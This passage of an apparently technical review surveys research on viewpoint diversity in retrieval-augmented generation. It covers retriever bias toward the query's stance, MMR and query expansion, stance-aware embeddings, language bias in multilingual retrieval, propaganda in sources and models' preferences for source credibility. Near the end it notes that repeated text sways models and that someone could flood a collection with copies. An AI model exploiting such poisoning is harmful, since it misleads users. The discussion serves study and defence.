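where p is the share of retrieved documents that express the supporting position and n the share that express the opposing one. If three of five documents support a claim and one opposes it, Δ is 0.67. Searching with the supporting statement raised Δ for every retriever on Wikipedia, and searching with the opposing statement lowered it. The web collections gave the same pattern, apart from one retriever trained only on Wikipedia.

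Chen and Choi call this retriever sycophancy. A person who believes ChatGPT is harmful and words the search accordingly will get more documents that agree. The language model then writes a well-sourced answer from them, and the user has no sign that a differently worded question would have produced different sources.

### Results from newer retrievers

The BERDS scores come from an earlier generation of retrievers, such as NV-Embed-v2, which led a major ranking of embedding models in October 2024. In 2026, Song and colleagues tested newer ones, including Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, on about 1,000 questions from the Stack Exchange forums. For "Why are so few foods blue?", one perspective is about how rare blue pigments are in nature, and another is about how people perceive blue food. These perspectives complement each other rather than conflict, so the results are only indirect evidence of how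 well retrievers find opposing views.

Their measure is also more lenient than MRecall, because it gives partial credit for finding some of the perspectives. Even so, the best retriever's top ten documents covered only 28.8% of perspectives when Song and colleagues counted just the documents in their answer key, and 39.5% when a language model judged every retrieved document. These scores are not comparable with those on BERDS, because the questions here have almost five perspectives each, but nothing in them suggests that newer models have solved the problem.

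Song and colleagues then searched with a written description of each perspective instead of the original question. The share of perspectives that the language model judged to be covered rose by 31 to 37 percentage points. They conclude that the documents can be retrieved and that the vector for the question is the weak point. However, the comparison favours this conclusion because they had originally collected the documents by searching with those same descriptions.

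### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known way to diversify results is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which dates from 1998. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Right Balance* that the popular software frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex both offer MMR as a single switch, with no guidance on when to use it.

MMR starts with a list of relevant candidates and selects documents one at a time. At each step it takes the candidate d with the highest value of

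λ · Sim₁(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim₂(d, s)

Sim₁ is the document's relevance to the question q. The second term penalizes the document for its similarity to the already selected document s that it most resembles. At λ = 1 the penalty disappears and MMR gives the ordinary relevance ranking, while lower values of λ put more weight on difference.

The penalty removes near-copies, but it can also remove the other side of an argument. Suppose someone asks whether a city should close its centre to cars, and MMR has already selected an article claiming that the closure would increase shop sales. Two candidates remain, with invented scores and λ = 0.5:

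| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the selected article | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closure would reduce shop sales (against) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.44 − 0.46 = −0.02 |
| The closure would make the air cleaner (for) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 |

MMR selects the article about air quality, so both selected articles support the closure. It rejects the opposing article because that article discusses the same shops, streets and sales figures as the first one. Agrawal and colleagues make the general objection that MMR penalises opposing documents for sharing vocabulary.

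Plain relevance ranking would have chosen the opposing article, since 0.88 is higher than 0.70. Setting the two MMR scores equal shows where the choice changes:

0.88λ − 0.92(1 − λ) = 0.70λ − 0.40(1 − λ)

MMR selects the opposing article only when λ is above about 0.74, so in this case it represents both sides only if the diversity penalty is weak.

The BERDS results are consistent with this. Chen and Choi tuned λ for each combination of retriever and collection, and the best values were between 0.75 and 0.99, although they also tried 0.5. MMR improved coverage in only four of the eight combinations and lowered precision in all eight. Chen and Choi suggest that the gains were small because documents can differ in meaning without differing in perspective.

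### Searching for each view separately

Query expansion changes the search itself instead of reordering its results. In Chen and Choi's version, GPT-4 first writes several different answers to the question, and the system searches with each one. It then takes the top document from each list, then the second from each, and so on, skipping duplicates, until it has enough documents. This uses the retriever's sensitivity to wording, since a search phrased as an objection tends to find objections.

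The table shows coverage of all positions in the top five documents, followed by precision, both in per cent.

| Collection and retriever | Plain ranking | MMR | Query expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 8.2 / 18.8 | 8.0 / 18.7 | 10.4 / 21.3 |
| Wikipedia, Contriever | 14.4 / 30.9 | 15.5 / 27.9 | 14.8 / 33.2 |
| Sphere, BM25 | 24.7 / 46.1 | 25.4 / 45.4 | 26.2 / 44.2 |
| Sphere, Contriever | 30.6 / 55.3 | 33.6 / 54.4 | 33.7 / 54.9 |
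| Google results, BM25 | 21.6 / 37.3 | 21.2 / 36.8 | 25.0 / 44.9 |
| Google results, Contriever | 26.4 / 50.5 | 26.6 / 49.3 | 24.8 / 52.6 |

Query expansion improved coverage in six of the eight combinations (the table omits two with DPR, the retriever trained only on Wikipedia). It raised precision in five and lowered it in three. With DPR on Sphere, it cut coverage by almost half, from 3.9% to 2.0%, so it cannot make up for a retriever that does not work on the collection. Neither method brought Contriever up to the 39.5% that NV-Embed-v2 reached on Sphere with plain ranking, and Chen and Choi did not test either method on NV-Embed-v2. A designer with an old embedding model may therefore gain more by replacing it than by diversifying its results.

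Query expansion also depends on the language model generating the relevant positions. For the question of whether people feel safer with a gun at home, GPT-4 wrote one answer about self-defence, one about the danger to children and one about opposition to violence. The system doesn't search separately for a view that the model fails to generate, which is most likely to happen with views that were rare in its training data.

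The extra call to a language model also adds time and cost to every question. Song and colleagues avoid it with a method called SPIN, which learns a small set of vectors from examples of questions and their perspectives. SPIN adds each learned vector to the embedding model's internal representation of the question, halfway through its layers, and so produces several versions of the question's vector. Training treats a perspective t as covered with probability

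1 − ∏ (1 − p_s(t))

where p_s(t) is the probability that version s covers it. Two versions that each have a 50% chance of covering a perspective together have a 75% chance. One good match is enough, so the versions are free to specialise. Song and colleagues report better coverage than with earlier diversification methods. But since they trained SPIN on complementary perspectives, its ability to find opposing ones is a separate question.

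A more direct approach is to instruct the retriever to find a particular stance. Many recent embedding models accept an instruction along with the query, such as "Find statements rejecting" followed by a claim. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) found that the models match the topic of the claim, but the requested stance has little effect on what they retrieve. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models tested, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. If both sides had equally many arguments, a retriever unaffected by the requested stance would return about 50% from the wrong side.

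Adding a reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, reduced the error only to 38.5%. This matters because developers often rely on a reranker to correct the mistakes of the first search.

Sparacino and colleagues trained the embedding model on sets of three texts: an instruction with a claim, an argument with the requested stance, and an argument on the same topic with the opposite stance. The model learned to place the first two close together and the third further away. On held-out data from the same source, the stance error fell from 39.7% to 2%. But when they passed the trained model's results through the untrained reranker, the error rose back to 35.3%.

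The training had a side effect that Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. The models came to rely so much on words such as "supports" and "refutes" that they retrieved more arguments with the right stance about the wrong claim. On one validation set, the share of such arguments rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and from 7.5% to 22.6% for Instructor-XL. Sparacino and colleagues suspect that the training examples pushed the models to concentrate on stance, because the wrong argument in every set of three texts was on the right topic. A more balanced set of examples, including arguments that a language model had rewritten to reverse their stance, reduced the problem for the stronger models.

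With a model like this, a system can run one search for each side and merge the results. A stricter design could reserve a fixed number of places in the results for each stance. Both designs assume that the designer can name the sides in advance, which is reasonable for a yes-or-no proposal but less so for a question like "What do sellers think of the new fees?"

### Indexing opinions as metadata

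For questions of that kind, Agrawal and colleagues propose Opinion-Aware RAG (O-RAG), which changes the index instead of the search. Before indexing, a language model reads each document and identifies which topics from a prepared list the author expresses an opinion on. It then splits the document into one entry per topic. For example, a forum post that praises the moderators but complains about fees becomes two entries. Each entry has labels for the opinion's sentiment (positive or negative), its intensity, the emotions expressed and the effect on the author's business. It also has labels for the author's business size, experience and region.

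The search stays the same. The embedding model converts the labels along with the rest of the text, so two posts with opposite opinions on the same topic should no longer have almost identical vectors.

Agrawal and colleagues judge the result by whether the retrieved documents reproduce the spread of opinion in the whole collection. MRecall cannot measure this, since it only checks that each position is present. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of work needed to turn one distribution into another:

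W₁ = minimum total of (share moved × distance moved)

Suppose 60% of the documents in a collection are positive (+1) and 40% are negative (−1), but the retriever returns 90% positive and 10% negative documents. To restore the original distribution, 30% of the returned documents would have to move from +1 to −1, a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The retriever would still get a perfect MRecall score because both sides are present.

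Replacing negative documents with neutral ones is a smaller distortion than replacing them with positive ones, and the measure also reflects this difference. If the retriever had returned 60% positive, 30% neutral and 10% negative documents, the same 30% would only have to move from 0 to −1, and the distance would be 0.3.

The experiments used more than 10,000 documents from forums for online sellers and 6,256 reviews of three hotels. Agrawal and colleagues compared O-RAG with an ordinary index of the same texts, retrieving 20 documents per question:

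| Collection | Distance, ordinary index | Distance, O-RAG | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forums | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Silverton, Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Ambassador, Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Ala Moana, Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

Five evaluators also compared pairs of finished answers to 48 forum questions without knowing which system wrote each one. They preferred the O-RAG answer in 79.2% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 65.0% to 89.5%. The evaluators were colleagues of the researchers, and their instructions asked which answer better reflected a diverse range of opinions. The result shows that readers can see the difference in diversity, but it does not show that the answers are more accurate or useful.

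The reductions in distance also call for some caution, because the labels that O-RAG adds to the index are used to measure its success. A systematic labelling error would therefore affect both the retrieval and the measurement. Agrawal and colleagues chose topics on which opinion was clearly divided, which may make the gains larger than they would be for ordinary questions. For the forums, they report statistically significant reductions with 10, 40 and 60 documents, but do not list a significant reduction with 20, the number used in the table.

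The labels may not be the main cause of the improvement either. In a separate test, Agrawal and colleagues split the documents by topic without adding labels. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the labelling model, the standard deviation of sentiment among the retrieved forum posts was 9.12 with the ordinary index, 13.1 with splitting alone and 11.56 with the full method. With Mistral Large, the full method did best, at 8.11 compared with 7.37 for splitting alone. A designer could therefore try splitting first and add labels only if they improve the results further.

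O-RAG also reduced the variety of authors. The share of business-size groups present among the retrieved forum posts fell from 78.3% to 68.1%, a relative fall of 13.0%, and the share of experience groups fell by 6.9%. Agrawal and colleagues traced this to irrelevant posts retrieved by the ordinary index. That index drew on a wider range of sellers, but only 24.8% of its posts mentioned the topic of the question, compared with 35.4% for O-RAG. Among posts that did mention it, O-RAG covered 9.6% more of the business-size groups and 31.6% more of the experience groups. The apparent loss of fairness therefore came largely from retrieving fewer irrelevant posts, although almost two-thirds of the posts O-RAG retrieved still did not mention the topic.

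### When diversification lowers answer quality

The case for varied documents is weaker for questions with a single correct answer. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared strategies on 250 biomedical questions. MMR with λ = 0.5 lowered contextual recall, which measures how much of the needed evidence the search finds, from 0.887 to 0.775, and lowered answer relevance by 0.037. MMR's penalty for similarity had excluded passages that resembled the selected ones but contained additional evidence.

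Brouillette and colleagues set out to explain why some studies find that diversification helps and others find that it harms. Their main test uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Every method selected five passages from the same candidates. MMR with λ = 0.5 made the selected passages more varied, raising the average distance between them from 0.450 to 0.574. But the share of needed articles that were selected fell from 78.7% to 58.6%, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 50.8% to 41.6%. The researchers argue that the facts needed for one question lie close together in the vector space, so a method that spreads out the selection replaces them with related but useless passages.

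The most relevant result for opposing views comes from ArguAna, a collection of arguments and counter-arguments that BERDS also draws on. The task is to find the counter-argument to a given argument. Plain ranking scored 38.3 out of 100 on the standard measure of ranking quality, while MMR with λ = 0.5 scored 0.2. The counter-argument is very close to the argument in the vector space, so favouring variety excludes it. This is a single run, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows the problem from the car-free city example occurring in a real collection.

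Diversification helps when the candidates contain many near-copies. Brouillette and colleagues added copies of passages with the sentences reordered, while keeping the number of candidates constant. Plain ranking then filled its five places with versions of the same passage and missed the second article. MMR began to do better than plain ranking when between 0.12% and 0.30% of all pairs of candidates were near-duplicates, few enough that a person looking through the collection might not notice them.

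Redundancy also arises without deliberate copying. News sites republish each other's articles, and indexing software produces overlapping chunks. When chunks overlapped by 75%, MMR found 85.0% of the needed evidence on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four facts, and plain ranking found 73.2%. The difference was much smaller on HotpotQA, at 76.6% against 75.0%. OpenAI's default 50% overlap creates the same kind of redundancy, but less of it.

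The number of facts needed to answer a question matters as much as redundancy. If one passage contains the whole answer, copies of that passage do little harm. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims that mostly have one relevant document each, MMR made no significant difference at any level of copying.

### A rule for deciding when to diversify

These two conditions lead to a rule that Brouillette and colleagues apply to each question. The system first selects the k nearest documents in the usual way and estimates how many of them are really distinct. The estimate is the Vendi score:

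T(q) = exp(−Σ μᵢ ln μᵢ)

The μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the selected documents, divided by k. Five identical documents give a score of 1, and five completely unrelated ones give 5. Four copies of one document and one completely unrelated document have nonzero μᵢ of 0.8 and 0.2, for a score of about 1.65.

Let h be the number of separate pieces of evidence that the question needs. The system diversifies only if

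T(q) < min(h, k)

A question that needs two facts triggers diversification at a score of 1.65 but not at 3. A question that needs one fact never triggers it, because the score cannot fall below 1. The calculation uses vectors that the system already has and takes about 20 microseconds.

The table compares the rule with its two alternatives on HotpotQA. The redundant version is the most extreme one tested. When the rule diversifies, it uses MMR with λ = 0.7.

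| Selection | Needed articles found, clean | Needed articles found, redundant | Exact answers, clean | Exact answers, redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | 78.7% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 41.7% |
| Always MMR | 72.8% | 74.6% | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| Rule | 78.7% | 74.3% | 50.8% | 47.8% |

The rule diversified for 0.7% of questions on the clean collection and for 93% on the most redundant one. It also worked on most of the other collections without adjustment. But Brouillette and colleagues took h from the answer key, and a real system would have to estimate it for each question. They suggest estimating it with existing methods that count a question's sub-questions, but did not test the rule with such estimates.

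### Varied wording and varied views

Other recent work reports more benefit from diversity, though for different kinds of variety. Lu and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming*, choose the whole set of documents together instead of one at a time. Their method balances relevance and variety better than MMR on ambiguous questions and questions with a list of answers. It improved the finished answers consistently but modestly. The method still measures variety as distance between vectors, so it would penalise an opposing article for shared vocabulary, as MMR does.

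Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested whether models answer more accurately when several different documents state the same fact. They used 1,900 questions about fictional events, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents of different genres, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia article, it answered 87.8% correctly.

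Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of genres. Another explanation is that the mixed set always included an encyclopedia article, the easiest genre for the models. On a larger set of 2,756 questions, the same model scored 84.6% with a single encyclopedia article and 61.9% with a single social media post. Most of the benefit may therefore come from including one clear document. The researchers also checked that every document contained enough information to answer the question, whereas a retriever that selects for variety may replace a useful document with a useless one.

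None of these experiments shows whether a system should retrieve both sides of a dispute, because they treat diversity only as a means to a correct answer. Brouillette and colleagues call this instrumental credit, as opposed to the intrinsic credit diversity gets when it is part of the goal. For a question about when a bridge opened, varied documents are useful only if they make the right year more likely. But if someone asks whether the town should replace the bridge, a set of documents without the opponents' case is deficient even if every sentence in the answer is true. Brouillette and colleagues explicitly exclude open-ended questions like the second from their conclusions.

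Their decision rule would not solve the problem for such questions either. Suppose a designer sets h to 2 because a proposal has supporters and opponents. Five articles in favour of the proposal that discuss traffic, cost, safety, noise and history could easily have a Vendi score above 2, so the system would not diversify. If it did, MMR would select for different wording and might move even further from the opposing case. The score counts distinct texts, but a rule for disputed questions would need to count distinct positions, which requires a model that detects stance.

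The settled and disputed parts of a question call for different searches. If a user asks about fasting with diabetes, the system can use an ordinary relevance search to find the warning about low blood sugar, removing near-copies so that they don't crowd out other risks. For the disputed size of the benefit, it can search separately for trials that found an improvement and trials that found none. Even then, a varied set of documents can produce a one-sided answer. The separate searches may also return a large trial on one side and a weak one on the other, because a search for a position finds documents that express it, however poor their evidence.

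## Retrieving accounts that differ by country and language

A search for each side of a dispute can still miss one side if its documents are in another language. This matters particularly for history, borders and wars. Two countries' accounts of a war may agree on the dates and battles but disagree about who caused it, who was to blame and what it meant.

The two accounts may also rest on different evidence. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Hungary and Wallachia, a principality in present-day Romania. Only 2 of the 119 sources in the three articles appeared in more than one article. A language model classified which side each citation supported, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

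| Edition | Pro-Romanian citations | Pro-Hungarian citations |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Hungarian | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| English | 31.8% | 0% |

Some of this separation is expected, because Romanian editors tend to read historians who write in Romanian. Creanga and colleagues did not measure the overlap for an uncontested topic, so it is unclear how much of the separation is due to the dispute. Whatever the cause, a system that searches only one edition misses nearly all the evidence the other editions rely on.

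Accounts of a war seem to depend on whether the language community fought in it. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, studied 2,542 battles from 158 wars in 20 language editions. They scored the verbs in each article for the power, agency and sentiment they imply ("defeated" suggests power, "survived" suggests vulnerability). Editions from communities that had fought in a war tended to portray their own side and the enemy differently, although some made their own side look more powerful and others less. Accounts from uninvolved communities were very similar. A designer could therefore include an uninvolved language to help find the facts that all sides share. However, the similarity is weaker evidence for those facts if editors translated one another's articles.

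### Which language the retriever favours

Putting documents in several languages into one index does not ensure that the retriever returns them. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) tested this in *Faux Polyglot* with 170 documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war, so that the models could not have learned about either in training. The documents came in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic versions that contradicted each other on facts or took opposite sides in the war. The researchers asked 43 questions in each language and tested eight embedding models.

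On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question, compared with about 20% if the retriever had ignored language. The wording of the question made no difference, so even a neutral request for different perspectives on the war mostly retrieved documents in the user's language.

The preference was weaker with real Wikipedia passages. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's embeddings were 1.29 times as likely to retrieve a passage in the question's language as one in another language, and the open model M3 was 1.64 times as likely. But for questions in English, 93.9% of the retrieved passages were in English, even though the index also contained passages in the languages of the countries in dispute. A designer who wants foreign accounts may have to search each language separately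 and reserve places for the results.

### Which document the answer follows

The generator has a preference of its own. Sharma and colleagues gave five language models two documents in different languages and compared each answer with the content of both. When one document was in the language of the question, 42% of answers followed it, 30% followed the foreign document, and fewer than 9% contained information from both. The rest matched neither. The preference depended on the type of question:

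| Type of question | Followed the document in the question's language | Followed the foreign document |
|---|---|---|
| Broad request for facts | 57.1% | 25.4% |
| A fact on which the documents disagree | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| A fact found in only one document | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| A choice between two contradictory facts | 28.7% | 27.6% |
| Neutral question about the war | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Question that assumes one side is right | 43.5% | 36.3% |

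The preference disappeared when the question included both answers, such as "Which year did the festival start, 114 or 32?" But only a user who already knows about the disagreement could ask that question. When neither document was in the user's language, the models followed English documents most often and Arabic ones least often. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) likewise reports that models cite the relevant document less accurately when it is in another language and the irrelevant one is in English.

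Sharma and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, but newer ones behave similarly. For *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected facts that editors had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but were missing from the English article. They gave eight models both articles and asked the same question in both languages. The closed models, including GPT-5.5, usually found the fact whichever language the question was in.

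The researchers then inserted a contradictory version of the fact into the English article. The models now gave the original fact far more often when the question was in the language of the original article than when it was in English, by an average of 55.7 percentage points. When the researchers swapped the two versions, the models still favoured the article in the language of the question. GPT-5.5 gave the fact from the English article for 76.5% of questions in English but only 20.4% of questions in the other languages. Prior beliefs cannot easily explain this, because the test used only recent facts that the models could not state without the documents.

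Ki and colleagues tried two remedies on three small open models, where the difference was about 60 points. Disabling eight attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) reduced it by only 4.8 points on average. Further training on examples reduced it to between 0.3 and 4.3 points. However, this training rewarded the models for giving the original fact, so it required knowing which version was right. In a real historical dispute, there may be no version known to be right, and a model that gives the same side's account in every language is still one-sided.

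A preference for the user's language also has advantages. *MLAIRE* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred search results in the language of their query. It also found that models answered more accurately when the retrieved passage was in that language than when an equivalent passage was in English. The system should therefore add foreign documents without removing local ones. It could also translate the foreign passages before the model reads them, as long as the translation keeps loaded words such as "liberation".

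### Territorial disputes

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, a dataset of 251 disputed territories with an average of 2.3 claimants each. For each territory, it contains the question of which country the land belongs to, written in the claimants' languages. BordIRlines, by Li and colleagues, adds Wikipedia passages to these questions so that researchers can change the languages of the sources and see how the answers change.

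Retrieving passages only in the question's language had mixed effects. It raised the cross-language consistency score of Command-R, a model trained for RAG, from 64.2 to 74.3, but lowered GPT-4o's from 79.9 to 77.2 and GPT-4o-mini's from 78.6 to 71.7. Retrieving passages in all the relevant languages raised Command-R's score further, to 78.7. It also reduced GPT-4o-mini's geopolitical bias, the tendency to favour a different claimant depending on the language of the question, from 23.6 to 0.9. When the researchers gave the models only passages from another language, the bias reversed, so the models were following the sources.

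Li and colleagues conclude that fears about conflicts between languages may be exaggerated, at least for Wikipedia. Ki and colleagues found a large effect, but they always gave the models two articles that directly contradicted each other. In BordIRlines, only about a fifth of the retrieved passages discussed the status of the territory, so the models probably saw few direct contradictions.

Consistency is also an incomplete goal. Using only English passages produced the most consistent answers because every user received the same sources. The answers would still be consistent if those sources omitted a claimant's case.

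A model can give different answers in different languages even when it retrieves the same source. For the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, the retriever found the same neutral English passage for questions in every language. GPT-4o used it to support Vietnam when the question was in Vietnamese, and the People's Republic of China when the question was in Chinese. The questions required the model to choose one claimant, so the results don't show whether it would otherwise have explained the dispute.

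### Napoleon in three languages

Historical questions usually call for a description, and a change of perspective in a description is harder to measure than a change of country. Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research*, using English, French and Dutch documents about Napoleon Bonaparte from several countries. The documents date from 1805 to 1819, according to a note on the conference video (2026), so they include accounts written during his wars. The researchers asked three Qwen3 models ten questions and compared the answers with and without retrieved documents.

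They used two standard measures of similarity. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore compares the vectors of their words. They also analysed sentence structure and semantic frames. A frame is the type of situation a word evokes and the roles in it, such as liberator and captive.

Frames can capture differences in meaning that word overlap misses. The invented sentences "Napoleon's army liberated the city in 1806" and "Napoleon's army occupied the city in 1806" share six of their seven words in order, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 6/7, or 0.86, even though the first evokes a rescue and the second a conquest.

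Mahadeshwar and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy. The answers were highly consistent in meaning by the standard measures, but the frames showed substantial shifts in perspective. Without retrieval, the answers in the three languages gave similar, "flattened" accounts. Retrieved documents made the perspectives more varied, in ways that differed by language. The researchers conclude that retrieval transforms the perspective of an answer as well as adding information to it.

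This is good evidence that the choice of documents affects more than the facts in an answer, although it comes from only ten questions and one family of models. Greater variety in frames does not mean that an answer is more accurate or fairer, since an answer that adopts the tone of a French army bulletin also differs from the flattened version. For a designer, the most useful result is that two answers can have a high similarity score and still tell different stories.

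### Separating facts from interpretations

The Romanian and Russian editions of Wikipedia give different accounts of the Soviet takeover of Bessarabia in 1940. Bessarabia, most of which is now in Moldova, belonged to the Russian Empire until the First World War and to Romania from 1918. Creanga and colleagues compared versions of the two articles from 2005 to 2024. Both articles now acknowledge the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union that preceded the takeover, but the Romanian one emphasises Romanian suffering, while the Russian one gives more space to the Soviet justification.

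A system can sort the claims in the two accounts before writing:

| Claim | Status | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union demanded Bessarabia in June 1940, Romania withdrew, and Soviet troops entered | Both accounts accept it | State it plainly |
| Germany had accepted the Soviet interest in Bessarabia in a secret protocol in 1939 | Both accounts acknowledge the pact | State it plainly |
| Soviet authorities deported inhabitants | Prominent in the Romanian edition, nearly absent from the Russian one until 2024 | Check it against other evidence, then state it plainly |
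| The takeover was an occupation, or a liberation | Interpretation | Attribute each view |

The deportations show why an answer should include more than the facts all accounts share. Otherwise, either side could keep a fact out of the answer by never mentioning it. If the evidence supports a fact that only one side reports, introducing it with "Romanian sources claim" would cast doubt on it without reason.

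The resulting answer might read: "In June 1940 the Soviet Union demanded that Romania hand over Bessarabia. Romania withdrew, and Soviet troops entered the region. Germany had accepted the Soviet interest in Bessarabia in a secret protocol the year before. Soviet authorities later deported many inhabitants. Romanian accounts generally describe the takeover as an occupation. Soviet accounts presented it as the liberation of land that Romania had seized in 1918."

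The last sentence refers to Soviet accounts because a language or nation does not have one fixed opinion. The Russian article's score for favouring the Romanian side rose to 72 out of 100 in 2024, above the Romanian article's 55. These scores are rough because they partly reflect how confident a language model was in its classification, but they show that a system should attribute a view to a particular source and period.

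Numbers need different treatment from interpretations. Creanga and colleagues argue that if one source reports 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a model should report the discrepancy and not an average, which neither source supports. They add that reporting a disagreement does not make the figures equally credible.

The instruction given to the model also affects how neutral its answer is. Creanga and colleagues gave a model conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles on the Night Attack of 1462, when Vlad the Impaler raided an Ottoman camp. When asked simply for a summary, the model scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality, often because it chose one side's version. It scored 1.00 when told to preserve the conflict and attribute each claim, but it also scored 0.97 when asked to write like a peer-reviewed historian, so the exact wording may matter little. Another language model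 assigned the scores, rewarding neutrality and attribution without checking whether the claims were true.

### The risk of importing propaganda

Searching in more languages can bring in state propaganda. Where a government controls the press, most documents in the country's main language may repeat the official account. If the system treats every language as a separate viewpoint, it includes that account in the answer whatever its merits.

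Propaganda may also affect the model itself. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested three models in 112 languages and found that the balance between Russia-leaning and Ukraine-leaning answers varied by language. Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may have shaped the training text, although sincere differences of opinion between language communities could produce a similar pattern. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 15 of 17 models gave inconsistent answers about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Several Western models scored worse in Chinese on the paper's benchmark, and the paper's tentative explanation is their Chinese-language training data.

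Searching in only one language does not solve this problem, because sources in that language may give one country's narrative without any sign that they do. Xia and Gomez-Zara cite research on the Croatian Wikipedia, where nationalist revisions of history persisted because power was concentrated among administrators. The Serbian edition, written in a very similar language, had no comparable distortions. A system that searched only Croatian pages would have repeated the revised history with citations, while a Serbian page could have revealed the contradiction. English is not a safe default either, since the English article on Posada had pro-Romanian citations but no pro-Hungarian ones.

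Users are unlikely to notice the problem. *Same question, different history* (2026) describes how models credit inventions to different people depending on the language. A student who asks in Portuguese may learn about the aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont, while one who asks in English may not. Neither is told that the language affected the answer. A system could at least state the languages of its sources.

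A system shouldn't settle disagreements by counting how many languages support each account, because some sources may be propaganda, but that risk isn't a good reason to exclude a language. A document from state media can alert the system to a claim, which it should then check against evidence from outside that state's control. The system needs further defences against networks of sites that pose as independent outlets. Sometimes the official position is part of the answer. Someone who asks about Crimea needs to know that Russia claims it and that Ukraine and much of the international community reject the annexation.

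Language is only a rough substitute for viewpoint. Xia and Gomez-Zara had to exclude wars in which the opponents shared an official language, because their method could not tell the two sides apart. A search in Russian may find both state media and exiled critics of the government, and a search in Spanish covers many countries with different histories. A retriever therefore also needs the country of publication and, where possible, the author's affiliation, so the index must include these details before the search begins.

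## Weighing the credibility of sources

When a system searches for both sides of a dispute, it may find a careful study for one side and a rumour for the other, so it has to decide how much to trust each source. If its designers don't tell it how, its decision depends on preferences the language model picked up in training. Several recent experiments measure those preferences.

### Preferences between types of source

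Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight (downloadable) models on 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, so the models could not have learned the facts in training. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible alternative, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions.

Each model received a pair as two tables and had to choose between the two values. In one version of the prompt, neither table had a source. In the other, each table came with an invented one: a government office such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", a local newspaper, a named person or a social media user. The measure of preference is the change between the two versions:

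source preference = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown)

Suppose a model gives the answer in table A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when table A comes from a government office and table B from a social media user. The preference for the government office is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any tendency to favour a value for other reasons. Schuster and colleagues also presented every pair of tables in both orders, because many models favour a table based on its position.

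All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

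This ranking is a reasonable first guess, but the models applied it even to offices and newspapers with no record of accuracy. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still picked one of the two values most of the time, although nothing in the prompt showed which was correct.

A designer can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the model which source it finds more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model stated a stronger version of the preference its behaviour showed, and in 38 it stated the opposite preference.

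### The effect of repetition

The ranking is easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 |
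| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 |

Every model switched to the social media claim in the first two cases, but the models stayed with the government in the third. They were therefore reacting to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, although a second user adds at least a little.

An ordinary retrieval system can put the same sentences in the prompt more than once by accident, because of overlapping chunks and republished news articles. Someone can also cause this repetition on purpose by flooding a collection with copies.

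Telling the model to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with training. They made a copy of a model, the student, and trained it to imitate the original model, the teacher, by minimising

0.2 · D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 · D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

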